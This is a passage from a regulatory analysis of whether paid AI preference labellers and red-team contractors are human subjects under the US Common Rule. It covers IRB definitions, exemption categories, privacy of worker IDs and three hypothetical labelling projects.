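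Almost everything people do reveals something about them, including the labels that researchers produce themselves, so a worker is not a human subject just because a label reveals something about them. A worker may still be a human subject even if the lab has no interest in learning about them.

When a worker picks reply A, a lab can take the click as a sign that reply A is better or that this worker prefers it. Only the second is information about the worker. A lab that has written guidelines on what "better" means, and rejects labels that break them, is using the clicks to learn about the replies. A lab that wants to know what people like is using them to learn about the workers, even if it later averages the answers. The guidelines are therefore good evidence of whether workers are human subjects. Workers told to "mark down any reply that contains a factual error" are making a judgment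 that others can check, while workers told to "choose the reply you would rather receive" are giving information about themselves.

### How IRBs word the test

IRBs explain "about whom" in their own ways, and the same preference task can meet one IRB's test and fail another's. Under Whittier College's *Do I Need IRB/HSPC Review?*, interviews about "things, products, or policies rather than people or their thoughts about themselves", such as interviews with students about cafeteria menus, may not count as human-subjects research. The guidance also excludes projects that collect information about policies, practices or procedures, even if the researcher identifies the person who provided it. An opinion on a chatbot's reply is much like an opinion on a menu, so a preference task would probably fall outside Whittier's test. University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Does my research involve human subjects?*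 also requires the data to be about the person rather than something else, such as a product or service.

Loyola University's test was much broader in the version that Kaushik and colleagues quote, from a copy archived in February 2022. A project met it if the researchers planned to publish or present the data and their methods involved either "direct and/or indirect interaction with participants via interviews, assessments, surveys, or observations" or access to identifiable private information. The information did not have to be about the participants, so any published preference study that surveyed workers would have met the test. Loyola University Chicago's *Is IRB review required?* later dropped this wording, but it still says that a project that includes interactions with living persons "probably involves human subjects data". Concordia University Chicago's *Institutional Review Board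 (IRB)* has the same two criteria that Loyola used to have.

The University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* (2025) asks whether the information is about the person, but interprets this broadly. It says that asking people what they think about something, or how they do something, "is usually about the individuals", while asking factual questions unrelated to the person is not. In one of its examples, a researcher asks students to think aloud while trying a new computer interface. The data are about the students, even though the researcher is interested only in the interface. Choosing the better of two replies looks like saying what one thinks about something, and writing a sentence to explain the choice is very close to thinking aloud.

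In another of Washington's examples, a researcher asks people how their hospital responds to breaches of confidentiality. Answers to the same question are about the people if the aim is to find out how many employees know the correct procedure, but not if it is to learn the hospital's procedures. Similarly, when a labelling project includes a pair of replies with an obvious answer to catch careless workers, the lab learns about the worker from the answer, not about the replies. But a lab that uses the answer only to decide whose work to accept is managing its staff, much as it would by checking a research assistant's work.

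The closest published match to preference labelling is a case in the US Naval Postgraduate School's *Is Your Interview or Survey Research “About Whom”?*. Researchers ask 30 soldiers to rate two systems, perhaps from 1 to 10, and use the ratings to work out which system is better. This is not human-subjects research, but it would be if the researchers used the ratings to measure how consistent each soldier is.

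The school also treats a question about the biggest threats to national security as being about the person who answers, because the answer is a general attitude, not "a concrete assessment of something within the squad leader's realm of expertise". UC Santa Cruz's *Human Research Protections Program (IRB) Definitions* likewise classes a political scientist's answer about who is the strongest candidate in a race as a general attitude. The boundary is not sharp, since a political scientist might consider judging candidates part of their expertise.

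The Naval Postgraduate School's approach probably fits preference labels best, because it depends on both the kind of question and what the researchers do with the answers. But it is awkward to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which needs labels on many subjects. The same worker may compare two fixes for a software bug and then two replies about immigration. The first comparison is like rating two systems, while the second is closer to the question about national security. An IRB reviews a project as a whole, and a project is human-subjects research if any part of it is, so a small share of prompts on contested topics could make the whole project human-subjects research.

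Kaushik and colleagues asked OHRP to explain what makes information "about" someone, for instance in a letter to institutions or a list of frequently asked questions. OHRP does not seem to have done so. Institutions also differ on who may decide whether a project involves human subjects. The University of Washington lets most researchers decide for themselves using its worksheet, while at the Naval Postgraduate School only the IRB's chair and vice chairs can. For research on coded data, HHS recommends that investigators not be allowed to decide alone. A researcher with a borderline labelling project would be wise to get the IRB's answer in writing before starting.

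### When it matters who does the rating

The symmetry argument depends on researchers and crowdworkers being interchangeable, and one can test this for a particular project. Suppose one competent person could do every comparison without tiring. If that person's labels would serve the lab just as well, the lab is buying labour. If the dataset would no longer serve its purpose, the lab is collecting information about a range of people.

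OpenAI's work on InstructGPT supports the symmetry argument. The company selected contractors partly by how closely their rankings of model outputs matched those of its researchers. Its paper reports that the contractors who produced the training labels agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with each other at about the same rate. So replacing a contractor with a researcher would probably have changed the labels no more than replacing one researcher with another.

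But that rate also means that two people disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons, perhaps sometimes because they wanted different things from an assistant. OpenAI trained its reward model as if each comparison had a single right answer, and for that purpose the contractors were interchangeable. The company also published the results of an anonymous survey of the contractors' demographics, which was clearly about the contractors, although the labels arguably were not.

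The argument is much weaker for projects that recruit people because they differ from one another. An early large example was PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. They recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries and surveyed them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model. The participants then had about 8,000 conversations with 21 models, including some conversations deliberately about values or controversial subjects. At the start of a conversation, a participant typically saw replies from several models and scored each one. The released data link each participant's scores to their survey answers.

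A single researcher could not have produced PRISM, even with unlimited time, because one person's scores repeated 1,500 times would not have shown how preferences vary. Under the first step of the symmetry argument, a task's status depends on its substantive features, and the variety of the raters is one of those features in PRISM. The team was right to treat the raters as research participants and ask for their informed consent.

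In 2025, researchers at Meta collected this kind of data on a larger scale for Community Alignment. They first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied more than the replies of 21 leading models did. If all the replies reflect much the same values, a choice between them cannot reveal that people disagree. The researchers therefore had a model write sets of replies that deliberately reflected different values, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. The released records include codes for the annotators and details such as their country, age and politics. A preference label here functions as a survey answer, even though the worker does much the same thing on screen as in Project A.

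Recent reward models also use such data to learn about individual people. The usual formula gives each reply one score for everyone. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, published in 2025, André Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind give each person a separate set of weights. In simplified form, the probability that worker i prefers reply A to reply B becomes:

P(i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢ · (f(A) − f(B))))

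Here f(A) and f(B) are lists of numbers describing the features of each reply, and wᵢ lists how much worker i cares about each feature. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results. Training finds the features from everyone's comparisons together. A new person's weights can then be estimated from a few of that person's choices.

Suppose A scores 2 for directness and 0 for caution, while B scores 0 and 2. A worker with weights of 0.8 for directness and 0.2 for caution gives A 1.6 and B 0.4. The gap is 1.2, so the model predicts that this worker will choose A about 77% of the time. For a worker with the weights reversed, the figure is 23%. If equal numbers of each kind of worker labelled the pair, the ordinary formula would estimate 50% and would not show the difference between the two groups.

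The weights estimate what a particular person likes. A lab that computes them generates information about its workers, whether or not it wants to publish anything about them. If it can also tell who the workers are, it may be generating identifiable private information and so meet the second part of the definition. *LoRe*, a 2025 method by Avinandan Bose and colleagues, similarly builds each person's reward from a small set of shared components, and the team tested it on PRISM and other datasets.

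Estimates of accuracy are a harder case because they measure each worker. Since at least 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method, researchers have been able to estimate each rater's error rate from overlapping judgments and give more weight to the reliable raters. A lab that uses these estimates only to clean its labels could say that it is checking its staff's work. If it publishes a finding about what makes workers reliable, it is in the same position as the researchers who measured the soldiers' consistency.

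### When a worker ID identifies someone

Even if a worker's labels are only about the replies, the lab may hold identifiable private information about the worker. Shmueli and colleagues state that a worker ID is identifiable private information. On Mechanical Turk, the ID belongs to an account containing the worker's full name, email address and bank account number.

The regulation is narrower than this, because it depends on whether the investigator can readily ascertain a person's identity. Amazon has the workers' account details, but the lab normally does not. Under its guidance on coded information, HHS does not treat data in secondary research as identifiable if the investigators cannot readily link the codes to people, for example because their agreement with the holder of the key forbids its release. A lab that hires workers directly is not doing secondary research, but the same definition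 of identifiability applies. If the lab has no way to link a worker ID to a person, the ID alone is a weak basis for calling the worker a human subject. Some IRBs still take the stricter view. UC Santa Cruz, for example, lists codes that link data to identifiers as personal identifiers.

Researchers may have been able to identify Mechanical Turk workers without Amazon's help. In 2013 Matthew Lease and colleagues reported that a worker's ID also identified the same person's account elsewhere on Amazon. Shmueli and colleagues write that a web search for the ID could lead to the worker's product reviews, which could reveal who the worker was. Researchers did not always keep the IDs private. For example, a 2015 paper on translation included a figure that ranked its crowdworkers and showed their IDs.

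It is uncertain whether the search still works. Shmueli and colleagues described it in the present tense in 2021, but they relied on the 2013 finding and did not report a new test, and nobody seems to have published one since. A lab cannot safely assume either that Amazon has fixed this weakness or that every ID leads to a profile. Even if the search no longer works, workers in old data could still be identified by someone who matched IDs to profiles when it did and kept the matches. Codes from other platforms may never have had this weakness.

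The safest course is not to keep or release platform IDs once the lab has paid the workers. Shmueli and colleagues recommend replacing them with new codes that nobody can map back to the originals. Random codes meet this standard if the lab destroys the table that connects them to the IDs. A hash, a calculation that turns each ID into a fixed string, is simple to use and hard to run backwards, but anyone with a list of worker IDs can run the same calculation on them and look for matches.

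Removing the ID may not be enough, since a combination of ordinary details can also identify someone. UC Santa Cruz gives the example of recording the age, rank and years of service of Marines at a small base. A dataset that lists a rater's age, country, religion and occupation can have the same problem, particularly if the rater also typed something personal to the chatbot. Workers may also identify themselves by accident, since a Mechanical Turk worker who contacts a researcher through the platform reveals their email address.

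A lab may also need names and bank details to pay people. Read literally, the second part of the definition would apply to any research lab that obtained these details, even for its own employees. Kaushik and colleagues accept that payment records are about the worker, but point out that the research does not analyse them. HHS's guidance on secondary research supports a similar limit, because it refers to obtaining or using identifiable information "for research purposes". Payroll records should therefore not make labellers human subjects if the records stay in the payroll office.

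SACHRP, an HHS advisory committee, considered whether photographs of faces taken from websites to train a model are really "about" the people in them in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It concluded that the rule's drafters did not intend anyone to ask this of identifiable private information, and that doing so would needlessly complicate decisions. An IRB that followed this advice would probably reject a lab's argument that the identifiable labels it kept were only about chatbots. However, the advice does not bind IRBs, and the committee was considering people whose data researchers collect, without specifically discussing paid labellers.

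The meaning of "identifiable" may also change. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine it at least every four years, because new techniques can make old data easier to trace. SACHRP said in October 2022 that the re-examination was overdue.

### The three projects at the third step

Project A's workers may or may not be human subjects. They choose the more helpful of two replies, and the lab wants a reward model, so any competent labeller would do. They are not human subjects under the reasoning of Kaushik and colleagues or in the Naval Postgraduate School's example of the two systems. This is probably the better reading if the lab gives the workers guidelines and avoids contested topics. The University of Washington would probably disagree, because the workers would be giving their opinions.

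Several small changes would make Project A's workers human subjects under almost any of these tests. The lab might compare two sets of instructions to see which makes people more careful, publish an analysis of why workers disagree, or fit separate preference weights for each worker. Asking workers to explain each choice in writing would strengthen the case for review at Washington. Deleting the worker IDs earlier would reduce the chance of identifying anyone, but it would not stop the workers from being human subjects if the labels were already information about them.

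Project B's 1,500 people are human subjects because the lab interacts with them to obtain information about their demographics and values, then analyses how that information relates to the ratings. Even Whittier's narrow test covers people's thoughts about themselves. The pseudonyms don't change this result. At the University of Washington, people whom the lab screens out can also be human subjects if the lab obtained information about them during screening.

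The lab could change the answer for Project B only by giving up the study's purpose. Dropping the questionnaire would make the project more like Project A, but the ratings would still concern contested topics and would probably count as general attitudes under the Naval Postgraduate School's approach. If the lab kept the questionnaire but promised not to publish results for separate groups, it would still obtain and use information about the people who answered.

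The Common Rule does not cover Project C, so its contractors have no federal status as human subjects. Suppose a federal agency funded it as research. The contractors' ratings of violent and sexual text would mostly be about the text, provided they followed guidelines. Their prompts are harder to classify. In a similar study, Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to draw unsafe replies out of a chatbot. Kaushik and colleagues think these workers may not have been human subjects, because what they wrote was not about them in the relevant sense. But Xu and colleagues also sorted the offensive language into types, so someone could infer which workers were inclined to use particular types, or good at using them.

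The contractors would become human subjects if the client, as part of such research, studied which of them were best at breaking the model's defences or how the job affected their sleep. Even a ten-minute questionnaire about their mood would be enough. Without a study of this kind, they might not be human subjects even after 390 hours of writing harmful prompts and reading violent text.

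## Does the project fit an exempt category?

A project with human subjects can avoid most of the Common Rule's requirements if it fits the exempt categories in 45 CFR 46.104(d). The HHS text has eight, and a project can combine them, but if anything the subjects do falls outside all of them, the whole project is non-exempt. OHRP's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), a draft guide to limited IRB review, adds that a project must meet the conditions for as long as it runs. Developers often revise their guidelines or add new kinds of prompt between rounds of labelling, so a project that is exempt in its first round could lose the exemption in a later one.

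Most of the categories have little to do with collecting human feedback. Category 1 covers normal teaching practices in educational settings. Category 5 covers studies of public benefit or service programmes that a federal agency conducts, supports or approves. Categories 4, 7 and 8 cover storing and reusing information, not collecting new ratings.

Category 6 exempts "taste and food quality evaluation and consumer acceptance studies", in which people typically try versions of a product and report which they like. A worker who compares two chatbot replies does much the same thing, but the category cannot cover a chatbot because its conditions all concern the safety of the food people eat. It also has no privacy condition, so a lab could record by name which of two crackers each person preferred and still be exempt. A lab comparing chatbot replies has to meet the stricter terms of category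 2 or 3 to be exempt.

| | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Take educational tests, answer surveys or interviews, or behave in public while researchers observe | Take part in a "benign behavioral intervention" and give spoken or written responses, or let researchers record them |
| Agreement beforehand | Not a condition | Required |
| Length | No limit | Brief |
| Effect on people | Not a condition | Harmless, painless and not physically invasive, with no significant lasting harm likely and no reason to expect offence or embarrassment |
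| Privacy | One of three alternatives | One of the same three |

Category 3 covers only research with adults. Category 2 can cover some research with children, but HHS's additional rules for children exclude surveys of children. A lab therefore needs adult workers to use either category, and Shmueli and colleagues note that researchers have trouble confirming that everyone on Mechanical Turk is an adult.

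### Is rating a "survey procedure"?

HHS does not define "survey procedures" in its section on exemptions, so reviewers have to rely on the ordinary meaning. Preference labelling has the form of a survey, since each worker answers the same written question about many items by choosing from fixed options. Researchers often pay survey respondents too. Two and a half hours of rating would be a long survey, but the category sets no limit on length.

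Much labelling is done to produce training data, whereas a survey is done to find out about the people who answer it, but this difference does little to rule out the survey exemption. If the lab wants to know only which reply is better, the labels are probably not about the workers, who are then not human subjects, and the project doesn't need an exemption. If the labels are opinions, they are information about the workers, which is the best argument both for treating the workers as human subjects and for treating the labelling as a survey.

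The argument does not help when workers are human subjects for some other reason. For instance, a lab that uses pairs with known answers to study what makes workers reliable is measuring skill, not asking for opinions. The study might still fit Category 2, which also covers "educational tests", including cognitive and aptitude tests. But it is debatable whether a test is "educational" when a lab gives it to paid workers outside any school or course.

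Prompt writing is harder to fit into category 2. A lab that asks people to type a question they would like to put to a chatbot is asking an open-ended survey question, since the answer shows what they want from the system. But telling workers to keep trying until the chatbot explains how to make a weapon sets them a task, in which they have to invent an approach, read the reply and adapt. If every written prompt counted as a survey response, almost any writing job would be a survey. A reviewer would do better to assess tasks like the weapon example under category 3, which covers tasks as well as questions.

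The 2017 revision made the choice of category more important by changing the wording of category 2. The old category covered research "involving the use of" surveys and tests, while the new one covers research that "only includes interactions" involving them (Walch-Patterson, 2020, *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*). If a lab also carries out an intervention, such as an experiment on its instructions, that part of the project has to fit category 3.

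### What a leaked rating could do

A survey is exempt under category 2 only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- the investigator records the information in such a way that nobody can readily tell who the subjects are, either directly or through linked identifiers;
- disclosing the responses outside the research would not reasonably put the subjects at risk of criminal or civil liability, or damage their financial standing, employability, educational advancement or reputation;
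- the investigator records the information in identifiable form, and an IRB carries out a limited review.

Whether information is recorded anonymously depends on what the lab writes down, so deleting identifiers later may not be enough. Project A's lab keeps worker IDs until shortly before training. If those IDs can readily lead to a person, the lab has recorded identifiable information, even if it later deletes them. The lab could avoid this by assigning random codes as the labels arrive and keeping the payment list in a separate file with no link to the labels.

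Even if the lab keeps identifiers, the project can still qualify as long as a leak would do the workers no serious harm. This is easy to show for most comparisons, since few people would suffer if an employer or neighbour learned which of two news summaries they found clearer. Ratings on abortion, religion or immigration are riskier because a reader could infer a worker's opinions from them. Prompts can be risky too. Someone who finds a named person's 50 attempts to get instructions for a crime, without knowing that writing them was the person's job, could easily assume the person wanted to commit it.

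A crowdworker's "employability" depends partly on ratings of their past work. Mechanical Turk calculates the share of a worker's past tasks that customers have approved, and customers can limit a task to workers above a chosen approval rate. Many vendors also keep their own accuracy scores. If a file leaked that listed worker IDs and how often each worker disagreed with the majority, other customers could exclude those who disagreed most, including some who had good reasons. A lab whose records contain both worker IDs and measures of accuracy should not assume that disclosure would be harmless, even if the subject matter is dull.

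A more common risk to a worker's employability is rejection. If a lab refuses to pay for a batch of labels it considers careless, the worker's approval rate falls and some later tasks become unavailable. The exemption's wording does not easily cover this, because the lab has disclosed its own verdict and not the worker's responses, although it could be argued that the verdict reveals something about those responses to the platform and, through the approval rate, to every later customer. The exemption therefore offers crowdworkers almost no protection against the damage to employability they are most likely to suffer. A lab can protect its workers by approving all good-faith work and dropping poor labels from the dataset without formally rejecting them.

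All three conditions concern information rather than how people feel while they answer. A lab that uses random codes can ask workers to rate hundreds of descriptions of torture and still meet the condition on anonymous recording. OHRP states in its draft that "there are no minimal risk conditions associated with meeting any exemption". This follows from HHS's reasoning when it first exempted surveys in 1981.

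Some universities add their own safeguards. Kennesaw State University's *Types of IRB Review* makes minimal risk a condition of exemption, and the University of Rochester's *Guideline for Exempt Status Determination* (2019) lets the board refuse an exemption if it is concerned about the subjects' welfare. A reviewer at either university could refuse to exempt the torture study. At a university that applies only the federal wording, the reviewer would need to find that the study includes an intervention as well as a survey.

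### When reading becomes an intervention

SACHRP, an HHS advisory committee, approved advice on category 3 in July 2017, before the revised rule took effect. The advice, which HHS publishes on its website, has ten questions for a reviewer and nine worked examples. It does not bind IRBs, but it is much more detailed than the regulation.

In the committee's view, a behavioural intervention can be a communication with the subject, a mental or behavioural task, or a change to the subject's physical, sensory or social surroundings. In one example, adults read a standard text alone in a quiet room while researchers record their voices, and the committee identifies reading the text as the intervention. In another, people look at photographs of faces with mildly sad, happy or frightened expressions. By analogy, reading a chatbot's replies could also be an intervention, which would put ordinary preference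 labelling in category 3.

Giving people something to read cannot always count as an intervention, because people have to read a written survey to answer it, and category 2 would then cover very little. A more workable test is whether the researchers want to know how the material affects people. If a lab varies the tone of replies to find out whether a confident style makes workers overlook errors, it is using the replies as an intervention. If it asks workers which of two replies is more helpful, the replies are just the subject of the question. By this test, most preference labelling belongs in category 2.

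Under this test, a lab that studies how violent or sexual text affects its workers must satisfy category 3 and show that the text is harmless. A lab that has workers read the same text only to label it can use category 2, which has no condition about harm, even though its workers may be just as upset. A reviewer worried about the content can reasonably rely on SACHRP's reading example to require category 3 in both cases.

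Kaushik and colleagues cite category 3 when they write that a significant portion of machine-learning research is likely to be exempt. The reviewer's choice of category matters little for a harmless task lasting an hour or two, but much more when the work is long or unpleasant.

### The conditions for a benign intervention

Subjects must agree to the intervention and the data collection beforehand. According to SACHRP, the agreement must be meaningful but need not be formal consent. People who know that researchers will collect data while they voluntarily complete a computer task may count as having agreed, but they must know they are taking part in research. A worker who accepts a task titled "Compare two answers" on a platform full of commercial work has agreed to do a job, but unless the description mentions research, the lab has probably not met this condition.

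A study that misleads people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agree in advance to being unaware or misled. SACHRP gives an acceptable example in which restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal. The researchers tell them that some aspects of the study will become clear only at the end, and then randomly vary whether they see suggested tips. A labelling lab could handle a hidden experiment on its instructions in the same way, with a sentence in the task description and an explanation afterwards. Including a few pairs with obvious answers to catch careless workers is probably not deception in this sense, because it doesn't mislead anyone about the purpose of the research. Telling workers that they are talking to a person when they are talking to a chatbot probably is deception.

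A study that deceives participants may not be exempt even if they agreed to be deceived. In another of the committee's examples, students use a simulated dating app, and a member of the research team posing as a possible date rejects each of them. The students have agreed to some deception, but the study is not exempt because many of them are likely to feel shame or humiliation.

Researchers may also collect data only through spoken or written responses, data that subjects enter themselves, and audio or video recording. SACHRP accepts a study that times people as they work on a puzzle, so a platform should be able to record how long each comparison takes. It rejects blood-pressure readings and wearable activity trackers, even though they carry very little risk. A lab that wanted to monitor raters' stress could therefore ask them to type in how stressed they felt, but it would lose the exemption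 if it used a heart-rate sensor.

SACHRP counts an intervention as harmless even if it causes boredom, worry about performance or the mild stress of a timed task, all of which are common in crowdwork. The investigator must also have "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing". SACHRP wants reviewers to consider who is taking part, so a medical photograph might be acceptable for nurses but not for the general public.

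A developer that chooses text because most people would object to it, or classifies it as hateful in its guidelines, has a reason to think workers will find it offensive. This weakens the argument that experienced content moderators will not be offended because they are used to violent and sexual text. Even if they are not offended, the intervention must also be harmless, and familiarity is poor evidence of that.

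### How long is "brief"?

SACHRP interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours in total, all on one day but not necessarily in one session. The limit normally applies to the intervention, not to the time spent collecting data. In one example, adults do an hour of mental exercises, with two hours of tests before and two hours after. The five-hour visit qualifies because the intervention lasts only an hour. When the intervention and data collection are hard to separate, the whole activity has to be brief.

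The intervention and the data collection are hard to separate in preference labelling, since a worker reads a pair, makes a choice and moves on to the next pair. If an IRB treats the reading as an intervention, all of a worker's rating time counts. Each worker on Project A spends 2.5 hours, which is within "a few hours". The requirement to finish on one day is harder to meet, because crowdworkers often do part of a batch and return later in the week. The lab could release each worker's 100 comparisons as a single batch that expires at midnight, though this would exclude people who can work only in short sessions.

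Each contractor on Project C works 390 hours over 13 weeks. Even if "a few hours" could mean as many as five, this is 78 times too long. SACHRP's advice applies the limit to the total time, which counts against any argument by the vendor that each task of a minute or two is a separate, brief intervention. In one of SACHRP's examples, nursing-home patients agree to have music played in their rooms every night. The committee considers this intervention benign but not brief. Its one-day limit is advice, and an IRB could allow a task spread over two or three days, but three months of work at 30 hours a week is not "brief" in any ordinary sense.

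### What a limited IRB review covers

If a lab records identifiable information and its disclosure could hurt the workers, categories 2 and 3 are available only after limited IRB review. For these categories, the IRB decides one thing: whether there are adequate provisions, where appropriate, to protect the subjects' privacy and keep the data confidential. A single reviewer can do this under the expedited procedure. Based on the preamble to the 2017 revision, Walch-Patterson lists what the reviewer may consider:

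- whether someone could re-identify people in data stripped of names;
- who will receive the data;
- how long the lab will keep it;
- how the lab will secure it;
- what harm would follow if someone lost, stole or compromised it.

These questions are useful for a labelling project, but Walch-Patterson points out that the rule gives little detail on what counts as an adequate answer. A reviewer who finds the lab's privacy plan too thin could ask for more information or move the project to expedited review. Walch-Patterson also notes that the text of the third condition refers only to identifiable information, while the preamble refers to identifiable information that is also sensitive or potentially harmful. This difference should rarely matter, because identifiable answers that could do no harm already qualify under the second condition.

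A limited review leaves out much of an ordinary review. The IRB does not have to weigh the risks against the benefits, check that the lab selects subjects fairly or approve a consent form. Under the Common Rule, an ordinary review must also check that there are additional safeguards for vulnerable people, including those who are economically disadvantaged, but a limited review for category 2 or 3 does not include this check. Shmueli and colleagues consider these safeguards relevant to crowdwork because many workers live in poorer countries.

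Oversight is also lighter once the work has begun. According to OHRP, the Common Rule does not require prompt reports of unanticipated problems to the IRB for these projects, or continuing review unless the IRB decides it is needed. For example, if several raters complained of nightmares, the rule would not require the lab to tell the IRB, though its university might.

The lab may need a new limited review if it changes its privacy arrangements. OHRP gives the example of a plan to share the data with someone who would not otherwise have had access. Adding protections does not require a new review. A lab that collects identifiable ratings for its own use and later decides to publish them would have to go back to the IRB. OHRP issued this guidance as a draft in June 2023 and does not seem to have finalised it.

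### Who decides that a project is exempt?

Shmueli and colleagues expect the vast majority of crowdsourced language tasks to qualify for an exemption, but they write that only an IRB can grant one. Kaushik and colleagues agree, citing 45 CFR 46.109(a). They add that a researcher at an institution governed by the Common Rule breaks the regulations by starting human-subjects research without IRB review, even if the research would have been exempt.

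The regulation is more flexible than either paper suggests. Section 46.109(a) gives IRBs authority to approve, change or reject research, including exempt research that needs limited IRB review, as Minot State's *Review Categories* also explains. It does not assign IRBs the job of deciding whether a project is exempt, and OHRP confirms that the revised rule does not specify who may decide. The passage Shmueli and colleagues cite to support their own claim, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, allows either the IRB or "an administration official named by your institution" to make the decision.

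OHRP goes further in an older set of answers on the HHS website, stating that the regulations do not require anyone other than the investigator to take part in the decision. But it recommends that investigators not decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. It would accept a system in which a researcher answers a checklist of clear yes-or-no questions, files it with the right office and starts work at once, as long as the system leads to correct decisions. HHS keeps the final say on any study it conducts or supports. The answers cite the section number from before the 2018 changes, but OHRP refers readers to them in its 2023 draft.

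Universities differ in who decides whether a project is exempt. The University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval* gives an administrative office, Research Integrity & Security, exclusive authority over exempt research. Kennesaw State allows qualified IRB staff or an IRB member to decide. According to Shmueli and colleagues, some universities require an IRB application for all research that uses crowdworkers, as a precaution.

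The two papers therefore give sound practical advice but misdescribe the federal rule. At most universities, a researcher who skips the application breaks university policy. The researcher breaks the Common Rule only if the project was not exempt, or if its exemption required a limited IRB review that never took place. This matters for AI labs because the federal rule allows a faster process than the papers describe. A university could write a one-page checklist for preference labelling, with questions about adult workers, random codes, contested topics and violent content, and let researchers start the same day if no answer raised a concern.

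In 2015, HHS proposed to develop a tool that reviewers could use to decide whether a study was exempt. Walch-Patterson reports that the research community would not support a tool it had no chance to examine and test. The final rule did not include the tool, so every institution still interprets words such as "survey" and "brief" for itself.

### Two reported decisions

Published determinations are scarce, and their reasons can be confusing. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares how medical students and language models respond to a patient's case when the patient's gender, the writing style or the format is changed, for instance to a dialogue or a summary. For each of 800 versions, three students answered whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic and whether they needed further resources such as a laboratory test. The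 36 students earned $60 an hour and gave informed consent. The US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work.

The researchers report that their institution granted an exemption under category 3 "on the basis that the study does not involve human subject research". Granting an exemption is different from deciding that a study isn't human subjects research, because the exempt categories apply only to research that does involve human subjects. The students very probably were human subjects, because the researchers collected their ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, and one of the main findings is that summaries and dialogues changed the students' own recommendations.

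Category 3 was a sensible choice for such a study because the researchers varied what people read to see how they reacted. It is more doubtful that the task was brief enough. With three readers for each of the 800 cases, there were 2,400 readings, or about 67 per student. At roughly five minutes a case, each student would have spent 5.6 hours on average, somewhat more than SACHRP's "few hours", and the whole data collection ran for 12 days. An IRB could reasonably have decided that a few hours of reading case notes was harmless enough for medical students, but under a strict reading of SACHRP's advice, each student would have had to finish in one day.

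The other decision concerns browsing histories. *ORBIT* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for systems that recommend web pages. Carnegie Mellon University's IRB approved an exempt protocol under which the researchers asked US adults on Mechanical Turk and Prolific to submit records of the pages they had visited. 1,747 people consented, and the researchers paid $0.40 for each submission that passed their checks. Before releasing the data, they replaced every page with a similar one from a public collection.

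A browsing history can reveal an illness, a job search or a political interest, which is usually more than anyone could learn from a few comparisons of chatbot replies. Preference labelling is also more like answering a survey than submitting a browsing history is. If the browsing-history project could be exempt, a careful preference-labelling study should have a good chance too. But neither decision concerned ratings for training a chatbot, weeks of work or deliberately offensive material, so they are poor guides to how an IRB would treat a project like C.

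### Plans to widen the exemptions

The categories may soon change. HHS announced in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering revising the Common Rule to reduce the burden on researchers and IRBs. Its examples include clearer terminology, wider exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities" and easier review of very small changes to a study.

By July, the plan was on the government's regulatory agenda as RIN 0937-AA16. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) lists it at the proposed-rule stage with the title "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight". HHS does not seem to have published a proposed text by early December 2026, so the current categories still apply and nobody outside the government can tell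 which activities would count as low-risk under the plan.

For human feedback, a definition of "survey procedures" would help more than another exempt category. HHS could state whether paid rating qualifies, and whether category 2 should still cover it when the material is likely to disturb people. If HHS widens the exemptions without deciding how to treat disturbing material, more labelling of violent text could go ahead without anyone having to consider its effect on the workers.

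### The three projects at the fourth step

Project A needs an exemption only if the IRB regards its workers as human subjects, most likely because the IRB treats their choices as opinions. The project should then be exempt under category 2, as a survey about which replies are helpful. Recording the workers' choices under random codes from the start would satisfy the condition on anonymous recording. Even if the file used worker IDs, disclosing it would probably be harmless, provided that it did not also rank the workers by accuracy.

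If the IRB prefers category 3, Project A still qualifies under certain conditions. The task description must mention research, and each worker should finish the 2.5 hours in one day. The lab should also check where its prompts come from, because records of real chatbot use can include sexual or violent requests. A lab that knows this has reason to expect that some workers will be offended. Filtering out those prompts would solve the problem and also make the project easier to defend under category 2.

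Project B fits category 2 better than category 3. The questions about demographics and values are a survey, and so is the hour of rating replies on contested topics, because the lab wants to know what different people think. Category 3 would be riskier because a reply about religion or abortion might offend some raters. The main difficulty with category 2 is privacy, since disclosing a named person's values and political judgments could damage their reputation or job prospects. The lab therefore cannot safely rely on the condition that a leak would be harmless.

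Whether Project B's data are anonymous depends on how much detail the lab records. Suppose it records each person's age band (out of five), gender (two), state (50) and religious group (eight). This gives 4,000 possible combinations for 1,500 people. If every combination were equally likely, about 69% of people would be the only one in the file with theirs. The real figure would be lower, because people cluster in large states and religious groups. Someone unique in the file may still not be identifiable, because many people outside it share the same details. But a colleague who knew that someone had taken part might be able to find that person's record.

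The lab could replace states with four regions and combine the religions into four groups, leaving 160 combinations with an average of about nine people each. It would then have a good case that the data are recorded anonymously, and Project B would be exempt without limited IRB review. If the lab keeps the finer detail and the IRB considers the data identifiable, the project needs limited IRB review. The plan to give the file to anyone who wants it would then be a serious obstacle, because the lab can hardly keep identifiable data confidential while publishing it. Restricting the file to researchers who sign an agreement would probably be enough.

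Project C falls outside the Common Rule, so it doesn't need an exemption. If a federal agency funded it as research and its contractors were human subjects, it would not qualify under category 3, because the work is far too long and the client deliberately chose offensive material. Category 2 would not cover the whole project either, because inventing prompts to defeat a chatbot's safeguards is not a survey in the ordinary sense. A single non-exempt activity would require expedited or full-board review of the entire project.

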